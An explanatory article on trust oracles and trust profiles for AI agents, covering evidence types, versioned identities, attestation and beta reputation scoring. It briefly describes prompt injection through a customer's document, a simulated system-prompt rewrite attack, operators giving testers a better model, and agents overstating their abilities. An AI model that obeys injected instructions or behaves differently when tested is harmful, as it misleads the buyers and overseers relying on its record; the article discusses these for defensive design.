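# Trust oracles and trust profiles for AI agents

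## What a trust oracle and a trust profile are

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as calling tools or making payments, towards a goal someone else has set. A trust oracle is a service that measures AI agents and publishes signed, short-lived statements about them, so that a person, a company or another agent can decide whether to rely on a particular agent. The oracle bases its statements about each agent on a trust profile, which is the body of evidence about that agent. The word "oracle" comes from blockchain programming, where a program cannot access anything outside its own ledger and needs an outside service to supply facts. No trust oracle for agents is generally accepted yet, though several parties have built parts of one.

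The demand for trust oracles and trust profiles comes from agents that deal with strangers. Agents can already connect to tools and each other through common protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that these protocols define how the parties communicate but leave each application to work out whether the other party deserves trust.

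Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a contract translated. It finds a translation agent that it has never dealt with and that charges $20 in advance. A good translation is worth $25 to the company, so the company gains $5 if the work is good and loses $20 if the work is useless or never arrives. The purchasing agent is the relying party, meaning the person, organisation or agent that must decide whether to depend on another agent. The translation agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. The $20 is the exposure, which is the most the relying party can lose if the agent fails or cheats.

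The purchasing agent gains $5 if the work is good and loses $20 if it is bad. If the probability of good work is *p*, the average result of paying is 5*p* − 20(1 − *p*) dollars, which is zero at *p* = 0.8. The agent should therefore pay only if it has reason to think the chance of good work is above 80%, and it has no basis for estimating that chance when the seller is a stranger.

### From evidence to payment

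Four stages lie between what the translation agent has done and what the purchasing agent does now: evidence, profile, attestation and reliance.

Evidence is anything that bears on whether the agent will do the job, such as ratings from earlier buyers, payment receipts, test results, or an outsider's check of finished work. Suppose an oracle sends the translation agent 50 ordinary-looking test jobs and a bilingual reviewer accepts 46 of the results, while 200 accounts have left the agent five-star ratings. The ratings may well be weaker evidence than the tests. The oracle chose the test jobs and saw the results, but one party may control all 200 accounts and make them look independent. Security researchers call such accounts Sybil identities.

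The profile sorts this evidence by task, property and version of the agent, and records how strong each item is. The 46 acceptable results would go under Spanish-to-English contracts, accuracy, current version, with a note that the oracle ran the tests itself. The entries for Japanese and for keeping documents confidential would be empty. A trust score is a number computed from the profile and meant to summarise how far others can rely on the agent, but it may not reflect which entries are empty.

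*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses "trust profile" differently, to mean a triple of a scenario (who relies on the agent), a configuration (how they rely on it) and the properties that need evidence in that setting. That profile describes an act of reliance and contains no measurements, but it explains why a profile in the sense used here needs so many separate entries. In one of the paper's cases, an agent writes a software patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, correctness and fit with the surrounding code matter most, because the developer will catch a patch that lacks them. If the agent commits the same patch unread, the severity of a failure matters more, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the software breaks in use. Likewise, a buyer whose lawyer will read the translated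 contract needs less evidence than a buyer whose agent forwards it unread to the other side.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named issuer that something is true of an agent at a stated time. In the example, the oracle might attest that a reviewer accepted 46 of 50 Spanish-to-English contracts from the current version last week, and that the statement expires in seven days. The signature lets anyone confirm who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't make the tests any better. The expiry date is part of what is signed, so nobody can extend it undetected. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a related design in which independent oracles each check one precondition of a requested action and sign the answer with their own keys. A trust oracle works in much the same way, but attests to facts about an agent rather than a single action.

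Freshness is how recently someone gathered the evidence, not how recently the oracle signed the statement. An oracle can sign a statement this morning that rests on tests from last year. Also, not every attestation concerns behaviour. Code attestation is hardware-backed proof of which program is running. A translation agent could pass it every day while translating badly, since the proof would only show that the program hadn't changed. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for agents on high-performance computing clusters, makes the same distinction. Remote attestation has traditionally established the state of a platform, whereas the proposed system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it is authorised to do.

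The last stage is reliance, which is up to the relying party alone. The purchasing agent checks the signature, the expiry, and whether the statement covers its own job. If the contract is in Spanish and resembles the test documents, the score of 46 out of 50 suggests a 92% chance of good work and an average gain of $3.00. Paying therefore looks sensible, although 50 tests leave a fair amount of doubt about the true rate. If the contract is in Japanese, the attestation is still valid but doesn't help with this job. The purchasing agent can also change the terms, such as by splitting the job or offering to pay on delivery.

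A buyer should not let a reputation score set the size of a payment. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a design for limiting what agents can lose to dishonest sellers, points out that a buyer who does this may put any amount at risk, because nothing in the reputation mechanism caps the loss.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude that one party takes towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of that other party. In the example, the purchasing agent may or may not trust the translation agent, which may or may not be trustworthy. An oracle gathers evidence of trustworthiness so that relying parties can adjust their trust to match.

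The match can fail even when everyone behaves sensibly. A buyer may trust an agent on good evidence and still lose the $20. In the encyclopedia's terms, that trust was justified but not well-grounded. In the opposite failure, an excellent translation agent gets no work because it has no record, and it can't build a record without work.

According to the same entry, trusting another party requires being vulnerable to it and relying on it to be both competent and willing to do a particular thing. For an AI agent, willingness depends partly on the operator, who could own a competent translation agent but keep the customer's money without delivering the translation. Vulnerability comes in degrees, and past some point, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it is trusting. Payment on delivery would be such a constraint, and it would reduce the need for a trust oracle.

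People disagree about whether anyone can trust software. Many philosophers hold that trust involves the possibility of betrayal, and an alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray him. Others hold what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, on which trusting someone is just seeing the risk of relying on them as low. Critics object that these views fail to distinguish trust from mere reliance. A trust oracle can be useful despite this objection, because a buyer with $20 at stake needs an estimate of the risk, and needs to understand the agent's motives only in so far as they help predict what it will do next.

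### Four tools that answer other questions

An identity check establishes who an agent is and who stands behind it. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, describes a case where that is not enough. A company uses a procurement agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and adjusts it to favor the supplier's own products. A check of the name would still pass, but an oracle that kept testing the recommendations might detect the bias. Sine, an executive at the domain registrar GoDaddy, concludes instead that a good identity system would also reveal the change of owner. It might, but the customer would still have to find out whether the advice had got worse.

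Capability benchmarks measure what a system can do on a fixed set of tasks. The model inside the translation agent could top a public translation benchmark while the operator cuts long documents short to save on computing costs. The benchmark result would be correct, but an oracle that submitted full-length contracts would report a poor agent. Pranav V and colleagues similarly argue that SWE-bench and HumanEval, two widely used sets of coding problems, primarily evaluate one way of relying on an agent. In their view, these benchmarks miss the problems that arise when an agent revises its work over many rounds or when other agents build on its output.

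A permission system decides what an agent may do. If the company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $50 with any supplier, the permission system will approve the $20 payment to any translator, even one whose work a reviewer rejected 20 times out of 50. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a research architecture for agents that work across company boundaries, therefore puts trust and policy in separate layers, alongside layers for identity, attestation and accountability. Commercial writing uses "trust" more loosely. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) describes "Know Your Agent" as covering an agent's identity, authorisations and permissions, none of which measures how well the agent works.

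A trust profile differs by design from a consumer credit score, which condenses a person's borrowing history into one number. Many lenders can use the same number because they all want roughly the same thing, repayment, but buyers of an agent's services want different things. Trust is usually a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X", in the formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Russell Hardin. Suppose the translation agent is excellent with Spanish contracts and hopeless with Japanese patents. A credit-style score of 85 would encourage buyers to hire it for either job, while a profile would encourage them to hire it only for the contracts. An oracle that publishes only an overall number loses this distinction.

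### Who is building what

The largest public system is ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from clients, and one for independent validation of agents' work. The contracts went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, though Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry there by mid-May. ERC-8004 stores evidence, and its designers expect separate services to do the scoring. The copy on Ethereum's standards site includes a warning that the protocol "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

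GoDaddy's Agent Name Service (ANS) starts with an agent's identity. An operator proves that it controls a domain name and receives certificates for its agent, and each registration is recorded in a public log. The project moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, in November 2026, with eleven supporting organisations. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* says that ANS covers only who an agent is, and that the receiving system decides what the agent may do. GoDaddy has also published a companion specification, *TRUST INDEX SPEC*, for a service that would read those logs, evaluate agents and score each from 0 to 100 on integrity, identity, solvency, behaviour and safety. As specified, this service comes close to a trust oracle. MolTrust's *Big names. Big announcement. All that AI. Same trust model from 1995* (2026), a competitor's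 blog post, objects that the relying party can check who signed a score but not how it was calculated.

Much of the remaining design work appears in Internet-Drafts, documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An individual Internet-Draft is a proposal that anyone may submit. The IETF does not endorse it, and it lapses after about six months unless renewed. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), for example, was an April 2026 draft with an expiry date of 15 October. Humotica's *AINS* (2026) proposes agent records that contain trust scores, and *AGTP-TRUST* (2026) sets rules for verifying an agent's origin through its domain or a public log. It is a mistake to cite such a draft as "the standard" for agent trust, but an easy one to make because drafts look like finished standards.

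Companies sell or host their own versions. AgentLair's *Agent Trust Score Explorer* gives agents a score from 0 to 100 computed from records of their actions, with marks for consistency, restraint and transparency. The agent on display has been building AgentLair. The identity firm Billions runs a public registry of attestations. A small service called trust-oracle probes paid web services and publishes their scores, so far on a test blockchain.

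Zhang and colleagues cite more than 550,000 agent identities registered by October 2026, a figure from the tracking site 8004scan, and more than 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026, a figure from a Coinbase blog post. The payments ran over x402, Coinbase's protocol for paying inside an ordinary web request. Neither figure is a count of working agents, because a single busy agent can make thousands of payments and an identity can be registered without a functioning service behind it. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file listing at least one service.

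## The agent a profile describes and the evidence it can hold

A trust profile needs a subject, and "the translation agent" covers several things. An AI model produces the text. A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. The agent can call tools, such as a glossary or a payment service, and may keep a memory of earlier jobs. The operator runs all of this under a name, which could be a web domain, a cryptographic key or a registry entry. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

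Buyers can only look up an agent by name, so an oracle has to file the agent's profile under a name. But most entries are about what the name refers to, and an entry becomes weaker evidence when that changes. An oracle can sensibly file the profile under the name the operator gives the agent and label each entry with the version that produced it. Four cases test how well this works.

### When the name and the agent come apart

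If the operator upgrades the model and keeps the name, the 46 accepted contracts describe a program that no longer runs, though the operator's history of delivering on time is still informative. An identity check won't reveal the switch. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, an agent's identifier is a fingerprint of its public key, and swapping the model changes neither the key nor the certificate. In simulations, the system stopped no swaps until the designers added a check on the model itself, which stopped them all. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, recommend reassessing an agent whenever it gets new model weights or a new owner, and treating a major update as a period of probation.

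The Agent Name Service draft handles upgrades by including the version in the agent's name. A full name consists of a fixed prefix, a three-part version number such as 1.5.0, and the agent's domain. Courtney and colleagues require a new version number and a new registration for every change to the agent's software or capabilities. The agent has an ordinary web certificate for the domain, which stays in place, and an identity certificate for the versioned name, which the operator must replace. Each entry in the public log links to the version it replaces, so a scoring service can collect an agent's whole history under the domain and still see which version each part belongs to.

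All this proves only which version the operator declared and when. If the operator swaps the model without registering the change, the log will not show it. The draft lists proof of the running code as future work.

In the second case, two operators run the same model, which is the normal situation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all depend on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). A test of the bare model can go into both operators' profiles as background. Results for one operator's finished agent can't go into the other's profile, because the other operator has written a different prompt and connected different tools. A buyer also can't judge one operator by the other's habit of keeping customers' money. But a flaw in the shared model is a reason to retest both agents.

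The third case is the sale of an identity. An ERC-8004 identity is typically a token that its owner can sell, and the feedback stays with the token. Someone could buy a five-star history and put a worse agent behind it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two models by the economist Steven Tadelis in which trade in names is not entirely harmful. In one, skilled owners sell their names to less skilled ones, which weakens a name as a signal of skill but doesn't destroy it. In the other, owners who are about to leave the market have a reason to behave well to the end because they can sell a good name.

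A profile can account for a sale if somebody notices it. Under the Agent Name Service draft, the registration authority rechecks control of the domain at every renewal and version change, and a monitor watches for changes in the domain's registered owner. Once the authority detects a new controller, it must revoke the old registration. These checks might miss a sale of the whole company, since the domain and the legal entity would stay the same.

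Finally, suppose the operator runs a thousand copies at once. Copies with the same model, prompt and tools are nearly one agent for testing purposes, so 50 test jobs spread across them are about as informative as 50 jobs sent to one. But the copies differ in memory and in what each has just read. Hidden instructions in a customer's document can take over the copy that reads it (an attack called prompt injection) and leave the other 999 untouched. An Agent Name Service name can't distinguish the hijacked copy from the rest, because it identifies a version on a domain, not a running instance. ATI's identifiers could if every copy had its own key, but then each copy would start with an empty record. Copies also share any flaw in their model, so splitting a long contract among ten of them does little to reduce a buyer's risk from that flaw.

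### Cheap new names

Marking entries by version is safe only if the operator's older history remains visible. Otherwise an operator with bad ratings could escape them by releasing version 1.0.1 with no substantive changes. Registering a new domain has the same effect and costs a few dollars. Friedman and Resnick used a game-theoretic model to show how this option affects a market and why newcomers are treated so poorly.

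In each round of the game, players from a large population meet in random pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim gets −1. After every round a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers take their places, so the average player stays for 1/α rounds. Everyone can see the complete history of every name, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

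With fixed names, players can easily sustain cooperation by cooperating with everybody except those who broke the rule in the previous round. This fails with free names, because a cheat can take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but one accidental slip would then end cooperation for everyone.

What survives is a convention of "paying dues". Established players cheat newcomers some fraction *q* of the time, newcomers put up with it, and everyone otherwise cooperates. The right size of *q* follows from comparing what a cheat gains with what the cheat loses, setting accidents aside:

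- Cheating a cooperative partner turns a payoff of 1 into 2, so the gain is 1.
- An established player averages 1 + α*q* per round, because a share α of opponents are newcomers and cheating one of them brings in an extra 1.
- A newcomer averages 1 − 2(1 − α)*q*, because a share 1 − α of opponents are established and being cheated by one costs 2.
- The difference between these averages is (2 − α)*q*. A cheat who takes a new name loses that amount in the next round, if still in the game, which has probability 1 − α.

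Cheating stops being worthwhile once (1 − α)(2 − α)*q* reaches 1. If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and *q* is about 0.58, so established players cheat newcomers more than half the time. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the other player gains 1, for a net loss of 1. The net loss over a player's whole stay averages 1/(2 − α), or about 0.53 out of a possible 10.

That loss is modest but unavoidable. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other convention does appreciably better in a large population where players make occasional mistakes. Old names must be treated better than new ones, or nobody would bother to keep a name, and a transfer from newcomers to established players is the least wasteful way to create that difference. Poor scoring is therefore not the only reason the good translation agent with no record gets no work. As long as agents can easily replace their names,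 buyers have reason to demand dues from it, such as a lower price or payment on delivery. The real situation is probably worse than the model suggests, because the model assumes that everyone sees an accurate history and sets aside whether players' reports are reliable.

They consider two ways to avoid the dues. The first is to replace them with an entry fee, but a fee large enough to deter rich players shuts out poor ones. In their example, players stay ten rounds and the rich care about money only a hundredth as much as the poor. A fee must then be at least 100 to cost a rich player the equivalent of 1, while a poor player's entire stay is worth at most 10. The second is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, then uses a cryptographic technique called a blind signature to sign the new identifier without seeing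 it. The holder stays anonymous but can't start over with another identifier.

For AI agents, a once-only identifier would have to belong to the operator, since anyone can copy software. The Agent Name Service draft partly provides this with an optional field for the operator's Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies. A scoring service can use the code to link all the agents one company has registered. The field offers no anonymity, and an operator could still get a new identifier by setting up a new company.

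### Nine kinds of evidence

Once an oracle has determined which agent a record describes, it can add nine kinds of evidence to that record. They differ in who produces them and what they can show.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The operator | What the operator claims to offer | Whether the claim is true |
| Credential | An outside issuer, such as a certificate authority | That the issuer vouched for one stated property | Other properties, and conduct since the issue date |
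| Pre-deployment test | The developer, an outside tester or an oracle | Results on chosen tasks for one version | Other tasks, other versions |
| Audit | An outside examiner | That certain controls existed when the examiner looked | How good the agent's work is |
| Client feedback | Past customers | What customers reported | Whether they are real and able to judge |
| Monitored conduct | Platforms and payment services that see the agent act | What the agent did on that channel | What it did elsewhere |
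| Code attestation | Secure hardware in the machine running the agent | Which program is running | How the program behaves |
| Proof of computation | The operator, for anyone to check | That a stated program produced a given output | Whether the output is any good |
| Money at stake | The operator, who deposits it | That the operator can lose it | Competence, and whether anyone will detect a fault |

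They also differ in how hard they are to forge, and self-description is the easiest to fake. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its skills and contact details, and a false card takes a minute to write. Hu and Rong add that a language model may overstate its own abilities without anyone intending to deceive. Signing the card doesn't make it true. Buyers still need the cards to find agents and to learn things that no outsider can keep certifying, such as whether an agent is available right now.

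To forge a credential, an attacker has to steal the issuer's signing key or else fool or bribe the issuer. Getting a genuine credential for the wrong thing is often easier. Courtney and colleagues imagine a payment agent about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and receives a valid certificate for it, because the most common type of certificate proves only that someone controls the domain. The format of a record can also mislead. Their sample record for an agent lists two claims in the same layout, but one comes from an outside auditor, while the other, a list of software components, has "self" as its issuer.

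An operator can fake a test result by reporting the best of many runs, or by giving testers a better model than customers get. An oracle can counter the first trick by running the tests itself and repeating them, and the second by posing as an ordinary customer. Even tests run honestly can omit a lot. Pranav V and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, a set of coding problems, records whether an agent fixes a fault once, but not whether three attempts would give the same patch or whether programmers later had to undo a patch that passed. They propose measuring both, which would need no new test problems.

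A fraudulent audit requires an auditor who is either complicit or deceived. More often, an audit becomes misleading without any fraud. In another of Courtney and colleagues' examples, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model, so the code is no longer what the auditor examined. Such audits typically happen once a year, whereas an agent's payment and dispute records can change within seconds.

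Client feedback covers qualities that tests measure poorly, such as whether a translation's tone suits its readers. A fake review costs whatever the system charges for an account and a transaction, which may be very little. Sincere reviews can also be unreliable, since a buyer who reads no Japanese can't tell whether a Japanese translation is accurate and may give five stars for speed. Customers may also keep complaints to themselves. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it, apparently because users feared getting it in return.

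Records of monitored conduct are harder to fake, since someone other than the operator can keep them. ATI's log records every action the system allows, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain. But the chain can't show an action that nobody logged, and an operator who keeps its own log can leave out unfavorable actions. An operator can also hire its own agent for sham jobs, paying only the transaction fees. Hu and Rong describe operators who build a reputation through genuine conduct on small transactions and then cheat on a large one.

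Money at stake differs from the other kinds of evidence because it changes the operator's incentives as well as informing the buyer. Suppose the translation agent's operator deposits a bond and forfeits it if an arbitrator finds that the operator cheated. The operator gains at most $20 by taking the $20 payment and delivering nothing, so if the arbitrator catches half of such cases, the bond must exceed $40 for cheating to lose money on average. But a thousand copies of the agent could each take $20 from a different buyer in the same hour, for a total of $20,000 against a single $40 bond. Hu and Rong list further problems: an operator can collude with the arbitrator, an attacker who mainly wants to do damage may willingly forfeit the bond, and large bonds, like large entry fees, keep out operators without much money.

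### The right program can still behave badly

Code attestation and proof of computation are the hardest kinds of evidence to forge, and people can easily read too much into them.

For a code attestation, a secure processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key protected by the hardware. The relying party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version's. Faking an attestation requires breaking the hardware or tampering with its supply chain. A proof of computation needs no special chip. The operator sends the output with a mathematical proof that a stated program produced it from a stated input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the program's internals. If the cryptography is sound, forgery is practically impossible, but honest operators need a great deal of computing power to generate the proofs. ERC-8004,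 by De Rossi and colleagues, provides for both methods, along with a cheaper substitute in which validators put up a deposit and run the task again.

None of this shows that the program behaves well. Suppose the translation agent proves that the approved model turned this Spanish contract into this English text. If the model rendered "must pay" as "may pay", the proof is still valid, because the approved model did make that mistake. As Hu and Rong put it, proofs guarantee "integrity, not alignment". An expert could read a short conventional program and work out what it will do, so knowing the code might be nearly enough in that case, but nobody can read a language model's weights and predict how it will handle every contract.

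Behaviour also depends on what the program reads. In one of ATI's simulations, an attacker rewrites the agent's system prompt. Without a defence, the attack failed 27% of the time because the model happened to refuse the new instructions. Once the system compared a fingerprint of the prompt with the approved one, the attack failed every time. This check doesn't catch the same instructions hidden in a customer's document, because the model, tools and prompt still match their approved versions. ATI treats that as a separate problem. The simulation also ran its comparisons inside the same process as the agent, without signed hardware reports, so the results show that an honest measurement catches a swap, but not that a dishonest operator would supply an honest measurement.

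Code attestation is most useful for showing that earlier evidence still applies. The test result of 46 out of 50 belongs to one program. If an attestation shows that the same program is running today, the result still applies, provided that what the program now reads and remembers doesn't change how it behaves. Likewise, a test of one copy applies to the other 999 if attestations show that they run the same program. An agent that rents its model from another company can attest only its own part unless that company also attests the model.

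### Six categories for the same ground

Hu and Rong sort the ways of establishing trust between agents into six categories. Four match kinds in the table fairly directly: claim is self-description, reputation is client feedback, stake is money at risk, and proof covers code attestation, proof of computation and signed logs. Brief means credentials, including certificates that record an audit's outcome. Constraint means limiting what an agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment or capping its spending.

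Constraint doesn't belong in a trust profile, and Hu and Rong call it "a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it". A spending cap protects the buyer equally well from a good agent and a bad one. Their scheme also has no separate category for pre-deployment tests, so test results can enter only as somebody's claim or credential. That is reasonable in a study of protocols, but it omits details an oracle needs, such as the tasks, the number of attempts and the version. Who issued a statement also matters more to an oracle than its format, yet their definition of a brief includes credentials that an operator issues to itself. The component list in Courtney and colleagues' sample record would therefore count as a brief, even though no outsider has vouched for it.

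Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They would require proofs and stakes for actions that could do serious harm, and would use reputation to rank agents but never to waive other checks. They compared protocol designs but ran no experiments, so their conclusion is best read as an informed design opinion.

### Declaring what is missing

Any profile of a real agent will have gaps, and a buyer needs to see them. Pranav V and colleagues propose a "trust profile declaration", a machine-readable statement of which uses of an agent have evidence behind them and which have none. They discuss only agents that develop software.

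The declaration would have an entry for each way of relying on the agent. They distinguish four ways, based on how much control a person keeps and whether the output outlasts the exchange that produced it. In assistive use, a person stays in charge and checks the output, while in delegated use the agent acts alone. In process use, the agent revises its work over several rounds, while in propagated use other people or agents build on the result. For each intended use, the declaration would state which of five properties have evidence behind them and how strong that evidence is. The properties are whether the output does the job, whether it fits the surrounding project, whether others can check it, whether the agent behaves consistently, and how bad its failures are.

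A coding agent's profile might list strong evidence that its patches work when a developer reads them first, but no evidence about how severe its failures are when other agents build on its code. According to Pranav V and colleagues, existing machine-readable descriptions of agents have no field for this distinction. A buyer would have to read the entries together, because some properties depend on others. For example, evidence that an agent's output is easy to check is much less useful when the entry for consistency is empty, because checking one run reveals little if the next may turn out differently.

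A companion proposal applies the same idea to individual pieces of work. An agent handing a design to another agent would attach a short record of what it had and had not checked. In the proposal's example, the unresolved item is a software dependency whose version nobody had verified.

So far this is only an outline. Nobody has fixed the format, defined what counts as strong evidence for each property, or worked out how to combine the declarations of several agents that work in sequence. The declaration is also a self-description unless somebody independent signs it or it links to evidence that others can check. A buyer can usually believe the gaps it admits, because an operator has little motive to invent them, but has more reason to doubt the evidence it claims, which the operator has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

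### How much evidence is public

For the best-known agents, much of the safety information in a profile would currently be missing. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, using what was public at the end of 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 resulting fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 fields related to safety (56%). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

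The findings page of the AI Agent Index names them as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It also reports that developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and that 23 have no third-party testing information. Developers report capability benchmarks somewhat more often, for nine agents. Leon Staufer, who led the work, says in Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* that many developers concentrate on the safety of the underlying language model and disclose little about the agents built on it. Buyers therefore have background evidence that many agents share, but very little that distinguishes one agent from another.

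These figures measure disclosure, so an agent with no published test results may still have been tested. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves. They wrote "none found" where they could find no public information and kept "none" for confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some developers may well have test results that they show only to customers. The distinction is easy to lose, and even the AI Agent Index's own home page states that 23 of the 30 "have no third-party testing". An oracle that fills in profiles from public documents will also have to choose between "none found" and "none" for every empty entry.

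The sample also favours prominent products. An agent had to do general-purpose work and show some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Staufer and colleagues caution that smaller agents may follow different patterns. The $20 translation agent would not have qualified, and nobody has published a comparable survey of agents like it.

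## How evidence becomes a profile or a score

The translation agent scores 92% if we divide its 46 accepted contracts by the 50 tested, but an agent that has done a single job well would score 100%. The usual remedy is the beta reputation model, which Jøsang and Ismail devised for online markets such as eBay (*The Beta Reputation System*, 2002). Researchers still use it for AI agents. *MiniRep* (2026) uses it as one of the baselines for a method that combines the answers of several agents in a debate.

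### The beta model

Let *p* be the agent's unknown long-run success rate. Before there is any evidence, the model treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This assumption is called a uniform prior.

Now the agent succeeds *r* times and fails *s* times. If the jobs are independent, the probability of that exact record is *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s*. Bayes's rule multiplies the weight of each possible value of *p* by this probability, then scales the weights to add up to 1. Because all values started with equal weight, the new weights are proportional to *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s* and form a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1.

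The estimate is the average of *p* over this distribution:

mean = ∫ *p* · *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s* d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s* d*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The last step uses the standard result that ∫ *p*^*x* (1 − *p*)^*y* d*p* from 0 to 1 equals *x*! *y*! / (*x* + *y* + 1)!. In effect, the model adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so an agent with one good job and no bad ones gets 2/3 instead of 100%. The distribution's standard deviation measures the uncertainty of the estimate. It is the square root of *m*(1 − *m*) / (*r* + *s* + 3), where *m* is the mean, and it shrinks as the record grows.

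Two agents can both have succeeded 90% of the time, one in 9 jobs out of 10 and the other in 900 out of 1,000. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 10/12, or 0.83, for the first agent and 901/1,002, or 0.90, for the second. A cautious buyer would also look at the 5% lower bound, the value that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability. This is about 0.64 for the first agent, the solution of 11*x*^10 − 10*x*^11 = 0.05, and about 0.88 for the second.

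The buyer in the running example breaks even at 80%. The first agent's true rate has a 32% chance of being below that, and the second agent's has practically no chance. The translation agent, with 46 out of 50, has a mean of 0.90 and a lower bound of 0.83. The agent with 1,000 jobs has the same mean to two decimal places, so a published score of 0.90 would hide the difference between them.

Jøsang and Ismail publish only the mean, rescaled to a range of −1 to 1. A newcomer with no record and an agent that has failed 500 of 1,000 jobs both get 0. An oracle can distinguish them by publishing the counts of successes and failures, or a lower bound, next to the mean.

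The calculation takes the counts as given, so someone has to decide what qualifies as a success. Jøsang and Ismail allow partial success, so a translation that is accurate but late could add 0.5 to both the success and failure counts. They also allow a job to count for more if more money was involved, which makes it harder to build a record out of trivial jobs. But the model treats weight as evidence, so a single successful job with a weight of 1,000 gives a mean of 0.999 and almost no apparent uncertainty. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiation between AI agents, a language model reads the public transcript and counts the good and bad events, each only once, and ordinary code turns the counts into a trust value.

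The model also assumes that the jobs are alike and independent. Fifty contracts built from the same template are closer to one test than to fifty, and even a long record may contain no example of a rare but serious failure. The lower bound of 0.83 is therefore best read as applying only to contracts like the ones tested.

### Discounting old evidence

An agent's behaviour can change, for instance when the operator replaces the model. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. The newest rating counts in full, the one before it counts λ, the one before that λ², and so on:

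*r* = Σ *r*ᵢ λ^(*n* − *i*), and likewise for *s*

Here *r*ᵢ is the positive part of the *i*-th of *n* ratings. An oracle can discard old ratings, because multiplying both running totals by λ before adding each new rating gives the same result.

Forgetting helps in the paper's example of an agent with 25 perfect ratings followed by 25 terrible ones. Without forgetting, the agent's mean ends at 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. With λ = 0.9, the mean would be 0.14.

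Discounting old evidence removes good evidence along with stale evidence. If each job counts as one observation, the total weight can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. The agent with 900 successes in 1,000 jobs then keeps the equivalent of about 10 jobs. If its failures were evenly spread, its mean falls from 0.90 to about 0.83 and its lower bound from 0.88 to about 0.64. Even an agent that never fails can't have a mean above 11/12, or about 0.92. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* keeps trust between 1/12 and 11/12 for a similar reason. With λ = 0.99, the agent keeps the equivalent of 100 jobs and a lower bound of about 0.84, but its score takes correspondingly longer to reflect a change.

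Another weakness is that the formula applies the factor once per rating, so an agent that has done nothing for a year keeps its score. An oracle could instead apply the factor once per week, or apply a large discount whenever the operator registers a new version. The second option fits how operators change agents, provided that they declare the change.

### Weighting reviewers by credibility

Adding the 200 five-star ratings to the 46 accepted tests would raise the translation agent's mean from 0.90 to 0.98. Whether they deserve that influence depends on who left them. Jøsang and Ismail scale each reviewer's feedback by the reviewer's own record. If a reviewer reports *r* successes and *s* failures, and has a record of *R* good marks and *S* bad ones, the oracle multiplies both reported counts by

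*k* = 2*R* / [(*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*]

A five-star rating then counts for 0.997 from a reviewer with 1,000 good marks and no bad ones, 0.63 from one with five good marks, and 0.29 from one with three good and three bad. A rating from a reviewer with no record counts for nothing, so if the 200 accounts are new, their ratings have no effect.

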